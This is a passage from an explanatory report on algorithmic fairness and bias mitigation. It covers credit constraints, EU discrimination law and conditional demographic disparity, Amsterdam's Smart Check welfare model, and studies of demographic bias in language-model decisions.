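The rankings also changed a great deal. The researchers measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For women in the Adult data, adversarial training gave a tau of 0.78 against the original ranking. Learning fair representations gave 0.002, so a woman's new position relative to other women was almost unrelated to her original one. Most output methods do not change the ranking, but equalised-odds post-processing randomly chooses whose decisions to change within each group.

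Reordering people within a group can be justified, but Goethals and colleagues prove that it makes sense only if the original bias changed their order, as it might if recruiters marked down mothers more than other women. If the bias left that order intact, separate thresholds are enough to correct the bias. The preparation-stage and training-stage methods in the study reordered people without evidence of which kind of bias was present. Mitigation has disadvantaged any woman it moved below a less qualified woman in this way, although the statistics for women may have improved.

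### Loans that harm the borrower

So far, a favourable decision has counted as a benefit. Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, tested that assumption for loans. They simulated 100,000 applicants from American credit-score statistics of 2003. Black applicants made up 12% of the total, and about a third of them would have repaid. Following earlier work, the researchers assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and that defaulting takes away 150. If p is the probability of repayment, a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if:

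75p > 150(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A model trained only for accuracy lends to anyone more likely than not to repay, so some of its loans already do harm on this measure. Demographic parity adds more such loans. With one type of model, it cut the gap in approval rates from 49 percentage points to less than half a point, mainly by lending to Black applicants who were less likely to repay. Of the five constraints in the study, it had the worst effect on Black applicants' credit scores. Only the unconstrained models and those constrained to have equal overall error rates left Black applicants better off on average. White applicants' results hardly changed.

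The size of the harm depends on the assumed credit-score gains and losses. When the researchers set the average gain and loss both at 100 points, only demographic parity still left Black applicants worse off than before they applied, although most of the other constraints helped them less than having no constraint. With a gain of 150 and a loss of 75, the differences shrank, but demographic parity still came last. The study also measures benefit only by credit scores and doesn't count the house or business that a loan might pay for.

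The effect also depends on group size. When Jorgensen and colleagues made Black applicants 88% of the pool, most of the difference between constrained and unconstrained models disappeared. The shortlist calculation suggests that this is because the smaller group's threshold moves further, so a group that makes up 12% of applicants receives most of the risky extra loans.

These results make it harder to describe positive discrimination simply as one group gaining at another's expense. A bank that approves a Black applicant and refuses a white applicant with the same chance of repaying has favored the Black applicant, but the loan may also harm that person.

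### Equality by making people worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise another bad result, "levelling down", in which groups become equal because some or all of them do worse. They blame measures based only on the difference between groups, since harming the better-off group reduces that difference just as well as helping the worse-off one. They also find that researchers in the field do not do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice.

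In the invented pool of 100 men and 100 women, the company invited 50 of the 60 suitable men and 30 of the 40 suitable women, which gives true positive rates of 83% and 75%. If it rejected five more suitable men, both rates would be 75%, and it would achieve equal opportunity without helping any women.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose judging a system by the harm it does to each group, and guaranteeing every group a minimum rate instead of requiring equal rates. If the minimum true positive rate were 80%, the company would have to invite at least 32 of the 40 suitable women, and rejecting men would not help it comply. But someone would have to choose the minimum, and a minimum can also create a preference. If only 30% of women were suitable and the company had to invite at least 40% of them, it would have to invite some who were unsuitable.

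The frequency of levelling down seems to depend on the type of data. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies of image and language models in which mitigation often made every group worse off. In their own experiments on tables of personal records, the disadvantaged group's selection rate fell in only 8 of 256 combinations. They suggest that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly and satisfy the constraint there, but violate it on new cases. Levelling down can still happen with tables, as it did when the method that selected 0.5% of people in the Adult data took favourable predictions away from women as well as men.

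### What old datasets cannot show

Many of these datasets are decades old. The law-student survey dates from 1991, the census records from 1994, the Dutch census from 2001 and the credit scores from 2003. The relation between sex, education and income has changed since then, so a method that achieves parity on old records may overshoot it on new ones.

The tasks also represent real decisions poorly. The task in the Adult data is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and a woman gains nothing from a prediction that she does. Lipton and colleagues tested their constraint on a dataset in which the positive prediction was that a credit-card customer would default. The unconstrained classifier predicted default for 10% of women and 12% of men, so raising women's rate towards men's meant predicting more defaults by women. The constrained classifier predicted default for 21% of women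 and 25% of men, which benefits neither group.

The most serious limit concerns the labels, which Goethals and colleagues assume are correct. They acknowledge that if the labels are right, it is unclear why anyone should depart from them to achieve demographic parity. If the labels are wrong, scoring decisions against them counts successful corrections as mistakes. In either case, the experiment can show how many people's decisions changed, but not which changes were preferential treatment. The admissions experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had planted the bias and knew its size. But they chose the affected women at random, and real prejudice probably does not affect women at random.

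A fixed dataset also leaves out what happens after launch, when different people apply and staff respond to the model's output. In Amsterdam, the bias of a welfare model changed direction once the city tried it on live applications.

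## Conditional demographic disparity: an attempt to fit statistics to legal context

The benchmark experiments could not show which of the changed decisions amounted to preferential treatment. This is a question of contextual fairness, which judges face in every discrimination case when they decide who is comparable with whom and what justifies a difference. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines how European courts make these decisions and proposes a statistic meant to inform their judgment without replacing it.

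### How European courts compare people

Under EU law, someone who alleges indirect discrimination must show that a rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage compared with people in a similar situation, whom lawyers call the comparator. EU legislation does not explain how to choose the comparator, so judges have had to decide, for example, whether part-time workers are comparable with full-time workers, and whether clinical therapists and pharmacists do equal work.

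The right population to count also depends on the case. The European Court of Justice (ECJ), the EU's highest court, refused to rely on figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. In another case, Bavarian figures were enough because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants.

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Judgments use phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women, and the ECJ has presumed discrimination where women made up between 80% and 89% of the people affected. One of the Court's advisers thought that 60% would probably be too low. Judges often use no statistics. When a German state gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, the ECJ needed no figures, because only men had to serve.

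Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the employer has to answer it. A neutral rule that burdens one group is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. Direct discrimination is lawful only where legislation expressly allows it.

Wachter and colleagues call this case-by-case approach "contextual equality". They think it is intentional and worth keeping, and that developers have no democratic authority to replace it with a threshold in their code. But they also find the courts' use of statistics inconsistent. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British case about a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, the ECJ said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who met the requirement and those who did not. In this case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, and the Court considered the difference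 too small. In other cases, the Court looked only at the people whom a rule harmed.

Looking only at the people harmed can fail to protect small minorities. Suppose a company employs 100 white people and 10 black people, and a new rule harms all 10 black employees. If the rule counts as discriminatory only when most of the people harmed are black, the company can pass the test by harming 10 white employees as well.

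### The measure and an example

Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a group's share of the people who lose with its share of the people who win. For women applying for jobs, the two shares are:

a = women hired / everyone hired

r = women rejected / everyone rejected

There is demographic disparity against women if r > a. This happens exactly when women's selection rate is lower than men's, so the measure is demographic parity seen from the other side. The conditional version makes the same comparison among applicants who share some attribute x, such as the department they applied to:

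r_x > a_x

The idea goes back to Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, who described an imaginary university where the choice of programme partly explained a gap in admissions. In the following example of an invented company, the choice of department explains the entire gap.

| Department | Men hired / applied | Women hired / applied | Selection rate, men / women | Women's share of hired / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
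| Sales | 48 / 80 | 12 / 20 | 60% / 60% | 20% / 20% |
| Research | 4 / 20 | 16 / 80 | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% |
| Both | 52 / 100 | 28 / 100 | 52% / 28% | 35% / 60% |

Overall, women are 35% of the people hired and 60% of the people rejected. Within each department, women's share of those hired equals their share of those rejected, because men and women have the same chance of being hired. Women do worse overall because most of them applied to research, which rejects four applicants in five.

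Suppose the company now has to hire men and women at the same overall rate, and each department keeps its number of jobs. There are 80 jobs, so 40 must go to women. Only 20 women applied to sales, and research has only 20 jobs, so the company would have to hire every woman who applied to sales and reject every man who applied to research. If the departments' original assessments were sound, those men would lose their chance because of their sex.

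The company showed a large disparity when it treated the sexes alike, and it would have achieved perfect demographic parity by discriminating. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) make the general point that statistical parity "neither establishes nor excludes discrimination". They offer this as a legal premise for their work on metrics, not as a finding. They add that a disparity can still matter in court because it may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

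One example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. The university had accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Using published figures for six departments, Wachter and colleagues calculate that women were 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected. When they calculate these shares within each department and average them, weighted by number of applicants, women make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, and so appear to have done slightly better than men.

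Wachter and colleagues attribute the differences between departments to chance, but the gap in Department A is too large for that explanation. The department admitted 89 of its 108 female applicants (82%) and 512 of its 825 male applicants (62%), a difference of about four standard errors. This does not prove that it preferred women, since the few who applied may have been unusually well qualified. But anyone looking for a preference would have to examine that department, and the average of 42% against 40% does not show that gap.

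### What the condition can hide

As with the imaginary university, a comparison within departments is fair only if the choice of department is a legitimate explanation for the disparity. In the invented company, managers might have steered women away from sales, or allocated few jobs to research because they undervalued work that women did. The conditional disparity would still be zero, because the calculation takes each department's applicants and jobs as given.

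The company might be able to close the overall gap without considering anyone's sex. If it moved 20 jobs from sales to research, each department could hire 40% of its applicants, and men and women would get 40 jobs each. That makes sense only if the company can use 40 researchers.

The problem gets worse as the condition becomes a better proxy for sex. If only men applied to sales and only women to research, women would be 0% of both the hired and the rejected in sales, and 100% of both in research, so the conditional disparity would be zero no matter whom the company hired. Grazioso and colleagues similarly warn that conditioning on a proxy can mask a disparity. They compare the choice of condition to the legal defence of objective justification, because both depend on a judgment about which reasons are legitimate.

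A company that fears a discrimination claim will look for a condition that makes its disparity disappear, while an opponent who searches every combination of attributes will usually find some disparity by chance. Wachter and colleagues therefore want courts to choose the conditions and decide how large a disparity is too large. They present conditional demographic disparity as a warning system that gives both sides the same baseline figures. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of many high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but, as Grazioso and colleagues point out, it does not specify how to measure them.

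### Tests on three datasets

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested what happens to the conditional measure when a developer enforces ordinary demographic parity. They used the COMPAS data on whether 7,214 defendants were rearrested within two years, the Adult census data on income, and admissions records from American public law schools. They trained classifiers under a constraint that set a minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates, and raised that minimum in steps from 0 to 1. For the conditional measure, they compared defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, people with the same education, and law-school applicants with similar grades.

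Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, where 1 means equality. The parity score is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. The conditional score compares a group's share of the favourable decisions with its share of the unfavourable ones, again dividing the lower by the higher, and averages the result over the categories of the condition. Each cell gives the result without the constraint, then the result at the constraint strength the researchers chose as the best compromise with accuracy.

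| Data and attribute | Parity score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Adult, sex | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.62 |
| Adult, race | 0.39 → 0.73 | 0.07 → 0.49 |
| Law, sex | 0.96 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| Law, race | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.71 |

In the Adult data, and for race in the law-school data, the constraint improved both scores. For sex in the law-school data there was little to correct, and the constraint made both scores worse. The COMPAS results are the most important because overall selection rates became more equal while defendants with similar records were treated less equally.

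Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggest that such a divergence may indicate reverse discrimination, which could be unacceptable in one setting and desirable in another. The scores cannot confirm this because, like the metrics in Chen and colleagues' experiments, they do not show which group does better.

The researchers also treat the difference between the two scores as the part of the disparity that the condition explains, but the scores are on different scales. If 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women succeed, the parity score is 0.89. Women are then 47% of the successful applicants and 67% of the unsuccessful ones, so the other score is 0.71 even with no condition applied.

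In the Adult data, the constraint reduced accuracy from 80% to between 60% and 70%. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been right 76% of the time, so the fairer model had little practical use.

The researchers had no legal or other experts to consult, and they describe their choice of conditions as arbitrary. They also acknowledge that grades may reflect past inequality. Prior convictions have the same problem. If policing was biased, a model that rates a black defendant as lower risk than a white defendant with the same record may be correcting an error.

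### The rejected applicant's complaint

So far the comparison has been between groups, but objections to positive discrimination usually come from individuals. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer whose model favours men. After the employer adjusts it, a man who doesn't get an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who did. Computer scientists usually describe this as a conflict between group fairness, which equalises some rate across groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

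Binns argues that the conflict is only apparent, because nobody can say who is similar without first deciding what the qualifications show. Suppose a college concludes that hardship has cost applicants from group A an average of 100 points on an admissions test. An applicant from group A with 1,500 points is then similar to one from group B with 1,600, and individual fairness requires the college to treat them alike. If the college thinks instead that the difference in scores comes from the applicants' own choices, it should compare the raw scores. Each assumption also has a matching group measure:

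| Assumption about the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Similarity on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Similarity on adjusted scores | Demographic parity |

On this view, the man who lost his interview is disputing the employer's assumption about why men had better qualifications. The view is persuasive when good evidence supports the assumption. Binns gives the example of a bank whose clerks were more lenient with men who repaid late. A woman's record of late payment then overstates how unreliable she is compared with a man, so adjusting it corrects an error.

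The argument is weaker between the two extremes. Suppose the average scores of the two groups differ by 150 points, and hardship explains 100 of them. Adding 100 points to every score in group A leaves a difference of 50 points, but demographic parity also removes the effect of those 50 points on admissions. The individual and group measures then lead to different decisions, although the college has made only one assumption about the cause. Binns acknowledges that decision-makers will find it hard to agree on how much of a disparity is unjust, and suggests that assuming all of it is unjust may be the most workable option in some contexts.

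The rejected man can also object that the woman who got the interview may never have faced the hardship for which the employer compensated her. An estimate of the average cannot show whether she did. Binns replies that every model generalises in this way, since it gives the same result to everyone with the same features. Judging each person entirely on their own circumstances, which he calls individual justice, would mean not using such a model at all. That is a fair answer to someone who defends the unadjusted model, but the man can still allege direct discrimination if the employer used his sex to reject him, whatever the employer believes about the causes of inequality.

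### Why similarity does not define fairness

Some researchers regard similar treatment as the definition of fairness. In the standard version, the difference between two people's chances of a good outcome must be no greater than the distance between them:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the people x and y are for the purpose of the decision, M gives each of them a probability of each outcome, and D measures the difference between those probabilities. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates the rule with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school. The distance between them is 0.01. A model that gives one of them a 90% chance of admission and the other 70% breaks the rule, because the difference of 0.2 is more than 0.01.

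Fleisher objects that a college could satisfy this rule by rejecting everyone. All similar applicants would get the same treatment, but those who could have succeeded would have good reason to complain. The same goes for a court whose software raises every defendant's risk score without justification. The rule therefore permits levelling down, as demographic parity does.

The definition is also circular. Whether family wealth should count in the distance between two applicants depends on whether it is fair to consider it, so the distance cannot explain what fairness is. Fleisher points out that if a developer asks a panel of people to judge who is similar, averaging their judgments will not remove systematic human biases. Some relevant values may also have no common scale, and then no single number can represent how similar two people are.

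Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several. It can catch abuses that group measures miss, such as when a college carefully vets majority applicants but picks minority applicants at random to reach a target number.

### Giving reasons for a single decision

A reason may be more useful than a score to a person who suspects unfair treatment. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2024) proposed a method in *Identifying Reasons for Bias* that compares someone who received an unfavourable decision with the most similar people and reports which of the person's attributes best accounts for the difference. It needs the classifier's decisions and a set of people to compare, but no training data or correct labels, and nobody has to specify in advance which group might suffer bias.

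In the paper's example, a model predicts that a Black local-government employee with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000. The method finds the five people who differ from the employee on the fewest attributes. All five are white, and the model predicts a high income for each. Three also have a different level of education, and two have a different type of employer.

The method then treats each attribute as an argument in a debate. The employee's race, education and type of employer all start with a weight of 1. When a similar person got the favourable decision and differs from the employee on some attribute, everything recorded about that person counts as an attack on that attribute. The strength of an attack is the proportion of the five people who have the attacking characteristic and differ from the employee on the attribute under attack. The final weight of an attribute is:

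1 / (1 + sum of (strength of each attack × weight of the attacking argument))

The attacking arguments can themselves be attacked, so a computer repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing. For race, the sum is about 2.44 and the weight falls to 0.29. The final weights are 0.39 for education and 0.48 for type of employer. The method reports race because the lowest weight marks the attribute that contributed most to the unfavourable decision.

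Waller and colleagues tested this on an ordinary classifier trained on the Adult data. For 70% of the 7,252 people with unfavourable predictions, all five similar people also had unfavourable predictions, and the method reported nothing. Being female was a main reason in 595 cases, being male in 130, being Black in 245 and being white in 86. Because the method also reports cases in which being male counted against someone, a man could use it after bias mitigation to look for a preference for women.

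Waller and colleagues also planted a bias by adding a random attribute that alone determined every decision. When the method compared each person with five similar people, it identified this bias in 56.4% of unfavourable decisions. In the remaining 43.6%, the similar people had all received the same unfavourable decision, so there was no difference to explain. The detection rate rose to 76.8% with ten similar people and 85.3% with fifteen. The researchers recognise that individual fairness is limited because a system can reject someone and everyone like them for the same bad reason.

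The five similar people serve much like a legal comparator, but a court would choose them differently. The method gives every attribute equal importance, so a difference in marital status counts as much as a difference in education. It also looks for patterns among real people rather than changing one attribute to see whether the decision changes, so it may report sex when the classifier relied on something that varies with sex.

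A report that being male counted against an applicant would not show whether he lost out to a preference or to a correction. The paper describes no test of whether such reports help people decide. It leaves plain-language explanations to future work, and for now the output is a list of attributes and weights.

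## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model whose bias changed direction

Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was a model for choosing which welfare applications the city of Amsterdam should investigate. In the city's first tests, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The city adjusted the training data until the difference had almost disappeared. In a later trial on live applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than migrants. Overcorrection could explain this, but several other explanations also fit the evidence.

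The most detailed figures come from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model from the city. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals. These did not exactly match the city's earlier results, but the direction of the bias was the same.

### How the model chose whom to investigate

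Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find problems in a higher proportion of them. For an applicant, the favourable decision is not being flagged, and a false positive means being investigated despite having done nothing wrong.

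The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. The model calculated a risk score from the 15 features and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

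The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. It decided that the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged should be equal across groups, because needless investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

### Biased against whom?

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
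| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

On the first three measures, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. On the fourth, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely than a flagged non-Dutch applicant to have done nothing wrong. A Dutch applicant could argue that the city was investigating Dutch people on weaker grounds.

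Both complaints can be true because the share of applications labelled investigation-worthy differed between the groups. The second and third rows together imply that this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% for Dutch applicants. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, of whom 177 had done nothing wrong. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, of whom 137 had done nothing wrong. The model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, but it also correctly flagged many more of them.

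The city's chosen measure is the second row, where the gap is fairly small, but closing that gap would not have equalised the third row. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, then among applicants with nothing to investigate it would still have flagged about 35% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. An innocent non-Dutch applicant could therefore say that the correction did not go far enough, while a Dutch applicant could point to the fourth row and call the same correction a preference. Both arguments depend on the labels being accurate. If caseworkers too readily labelled non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, the true gap in the third row could be larger or smaller, depending on which applications they misjudged.

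When groups differ in how many applications are faulty, an imperfect model cannot equalise every error rate at once, but some gaps can shrink together. Flagging fewer innocent non-Dutch applicants, for instance, would have narrowed the gaps in the first three rows. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, so that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

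### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals, the widest gap by nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city responded with reweighting, a version of the method that Kamiran and Calders called reweighing. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy cases involving Western nationals and less to those involving non-Western nationals, and did the opposite for cases that were not investigation-worthy. As with the ten job applicants, the aim was to make the investigation-worthy label equally common in both groups after weighting.

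Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the weights could only change how it used the 15 features. The weights could therefore help people they were not meant to help, as the constraint that favoured long-haired men did. If having several registered addresses was more common among non-Western nationals, for example, a Dutch applicant with several addresses might benefit too.

In tests before the pilot, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals, as the city had intended. Guo and colleagues report that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had closed as well. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between men and women remained because the city had not tried to correct it.

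The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting increased the difference. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The reporters could compare the model before and after reweighting, so this is better evidence of a side effect than anything from the live pilot. Some parents may have been investigated because of an adjustment meant to help another group, although many parents may also have belonged to that group.

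Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postal codes.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own accounts it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. In tests, the first model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch nationals, and men more often than women.

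Only the change in bias by nationality could be positive discrimination in favour of a disadvantaged group, because the change in bias by sex left women, historically the disadvantaged sex, worse off.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than investigations under the old process. But according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a page on the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The evaluation's bias analysis was inconclusive because the city could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

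The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, partly because the sources disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. Guo and colleagues write that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving the city with nothing to compare it with. In its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city mentions an employee who checked the model's label. Such a check can show whether a flag was justified, but not whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

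### Did reweighting overcorrect?

The direction of the change is the best evidence that the weights caused it. They pushed the model towards flagging fewer non-Western nationals and more Western ones, and the new gap was in that direction.

Reweighting can also reverse a gap when nothing else changes. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reweighting is not Harmless* by training six types of classifier on identical simulated records, with and without reweighting, and repeating the exercise 3,000 times. They measured the proportion of true cases that a classifier missed in each group. With logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reweighting usually narrowed the gap without reversing it, for example from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. But in one setting, reweighting changed a decision tree's gap from 0.3 points to 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

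Unlike Smart Check, these classifiers were given each person's group membership. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effect may differ when a model must rely on other features. Their result therefore suggests that overcorrection was possible in Amsterdam, but does not show how likely it was.

The reversal is hard to explain as overcorrection, mainly because the same reweighted model had produced nearly equal results on the earlier applications. If the weights were too strong, the reversal should have appeared there. The sex gap is also hard to explain this way, because it remained after reweighting and then reversed in the pilot. Something other than the weights must have changed between the two tests.

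One difference was that the earlier test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, while the pilot used new ones from 2023. If the link between nationality and features such as assets had weakened by then, the original model might have been less biased on the new applications, and a correction that suited the old ones would have been too large. That would still be overcorrection, but the city could not have detected it by testing on the old applications.

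The threshold may also have contributed. Lighthouse Reports thinks it was too low for the pilot, since the model had learned from data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. It treats this as a separate problem from the bias, but a low threshold can affect the city's measure of bias. At a threshold of zero, the model would flag everyone, and the share of each group wrongly flagged would be the share with nothing to investigate. In the first model's data, that was 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. A threshold that is too low can therefore make the model look biased against the Dutch. The effect was probably smaller in the pilot, where the model scored all incoming applications and most people in both groups presumably had nothing to investigate.

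The weights alone also cannot account for the model's fall in performance in the pilot, because the reweighted model had done well in internal tests. In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting always changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. A model that no longer fits the people it scores may make new errors about any group, including errors unrelated to mitigation.

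Another possible explanation is the labels, which depended on someone's subjective judgment of whether each flag was right. When the city examined its caseworkers' own decisions, it found that they, like the model in the pilot, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Investigators may have cleared Dutch people and women more readily, which would make flags against those groups look mistaken more often. Nobody appears to have tested this.

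The apparent reversal could also be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean that 80 men and about 98 women were wrongly flagged. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 15% of the time. Chance would be a less plausible explanation if the rate of wrong flags were higher.

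### The comparison that was missing

Lighthouse Reports compared the reweighted model's results in the pilot with the original model's results on earlier applications. The model and the applicants both differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reweighting.

To do that, the city needed to run the original model alongside the reweighted one on the pilot applications, with thresholds set so that each flagged the same number of people. Investigators could then have checked everyone either model flagged, without knowing which model had flagged them. Checking a random sample of the other applications would have shown what both models missed. The city could have made these extra checks without consequences for the applicants, as it had in the earlier test.

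If the original model had treated the two nationality groups about equally while the reweighted one wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the weights would have been the cause. If both models had wrongly flagged more Dutch people by a similar margin, the difference would have come from the applicants, the threshold or the labels. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds would have tested the effect of the threshold. To test the labels, a second investigator could have judged the same cases without seeing the applicant's nationality or the first investigator's conclusion.

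Even a clear result would not have settled which measure of bias to use. A model can wrongly flag a larger share of all Dutch applicants than of all non-Dutch applicants, yet still be more likely to flag an innocent non-Dutch applicant than an innocent Dutch one. This can happen if a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants are innocent.

### The city's decision

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city said it could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The council agreed to end the project in April 2024.

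That was a reasonable decision for a system that could send investigators to people's homes, and the city did not have to prove overcorrection to justify it. But the decision also returned the first screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

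## Claude and Gemini: generative models that leaned towards disadvantaged groups

Amsterdam's weights had a single purpose, and the city could have measured their effect by running its model with and without them. Large language models, which generate text from a written prompt, are harder to examine. They first learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then use post-training to teach them to follow instructions and avoid prejudiced or harmful answers. If the finished model favours a Black job applicant over a white one with the same record, there is no group threshold that could have caused it.

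### Seventy decisions by Claude 2.0

An early study, Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), tested the company's own model, Claude 2.0, on 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, such as whether to make a job offer, pay out an insurance claim or grant a work visa. A language model wrote the scenarios and human reviewers checked them. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender in each scenario, using nine ages from 20 to 100, five racial groups and three genders (male, female and non-binary). This produced 135 versions of each scenario and 9,450 questions in all. A second set of questions used names to suggest race and gender rather than stating them.

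The researchers recorded the probability p that Claude would answer yes, and converted it into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The discrimination score is the average difference in the log-odds of a yes between a group and the baseline, a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0.5 means the group's odds of a yes are 1.65 times the baseline's. That raises a 50% probability to 62%, but a 90% probability only to 94%, so the same score changes more decisions when the cases are close.

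Claude 2.0 had positive scores for women and non-binary people compared with men, and for every other racial group compared with white people. Race had a larger effect when the prompt stated it than when a name implied it. People over 60, however, were less likely to get a yes than the baseline.

Simple additions to the prompt reduced both kinds of discrimination. Anthropic tried asking the model for an unbiased answer and asking it to explain its reasoning while avoiding stereotypes. Two other additions nearly eliminated the differences: a statement that discrimination is illegal and an instruction to pretend that the prompt contained no demographic information. The company said it did not endorse using its models for such decisions. Alex Tamkin presented a later version of *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* at a workshop in December 2024. It covered six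 Claude models and again found positive and negative discrimination in some settings.

In the study, any score above zero counted as positive discrimination, a statistical usage rather than the British legal one. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the results cannot show whether the people who gained deserved to. But the cause is clearer than in Amsterdam's pilot. Only the demographic details changed between versions, so they must have caused the difference.

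### Screening job applicants

Later researchers applied the same idea to hiring, following correspondence experiments, in which economists send employers matching applications under different names. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They asked commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and several open ones whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

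The four open models' interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points when the prompt contained only a basic description of the task. The researchers then added the name, location and published culture description of a real company, Meta. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

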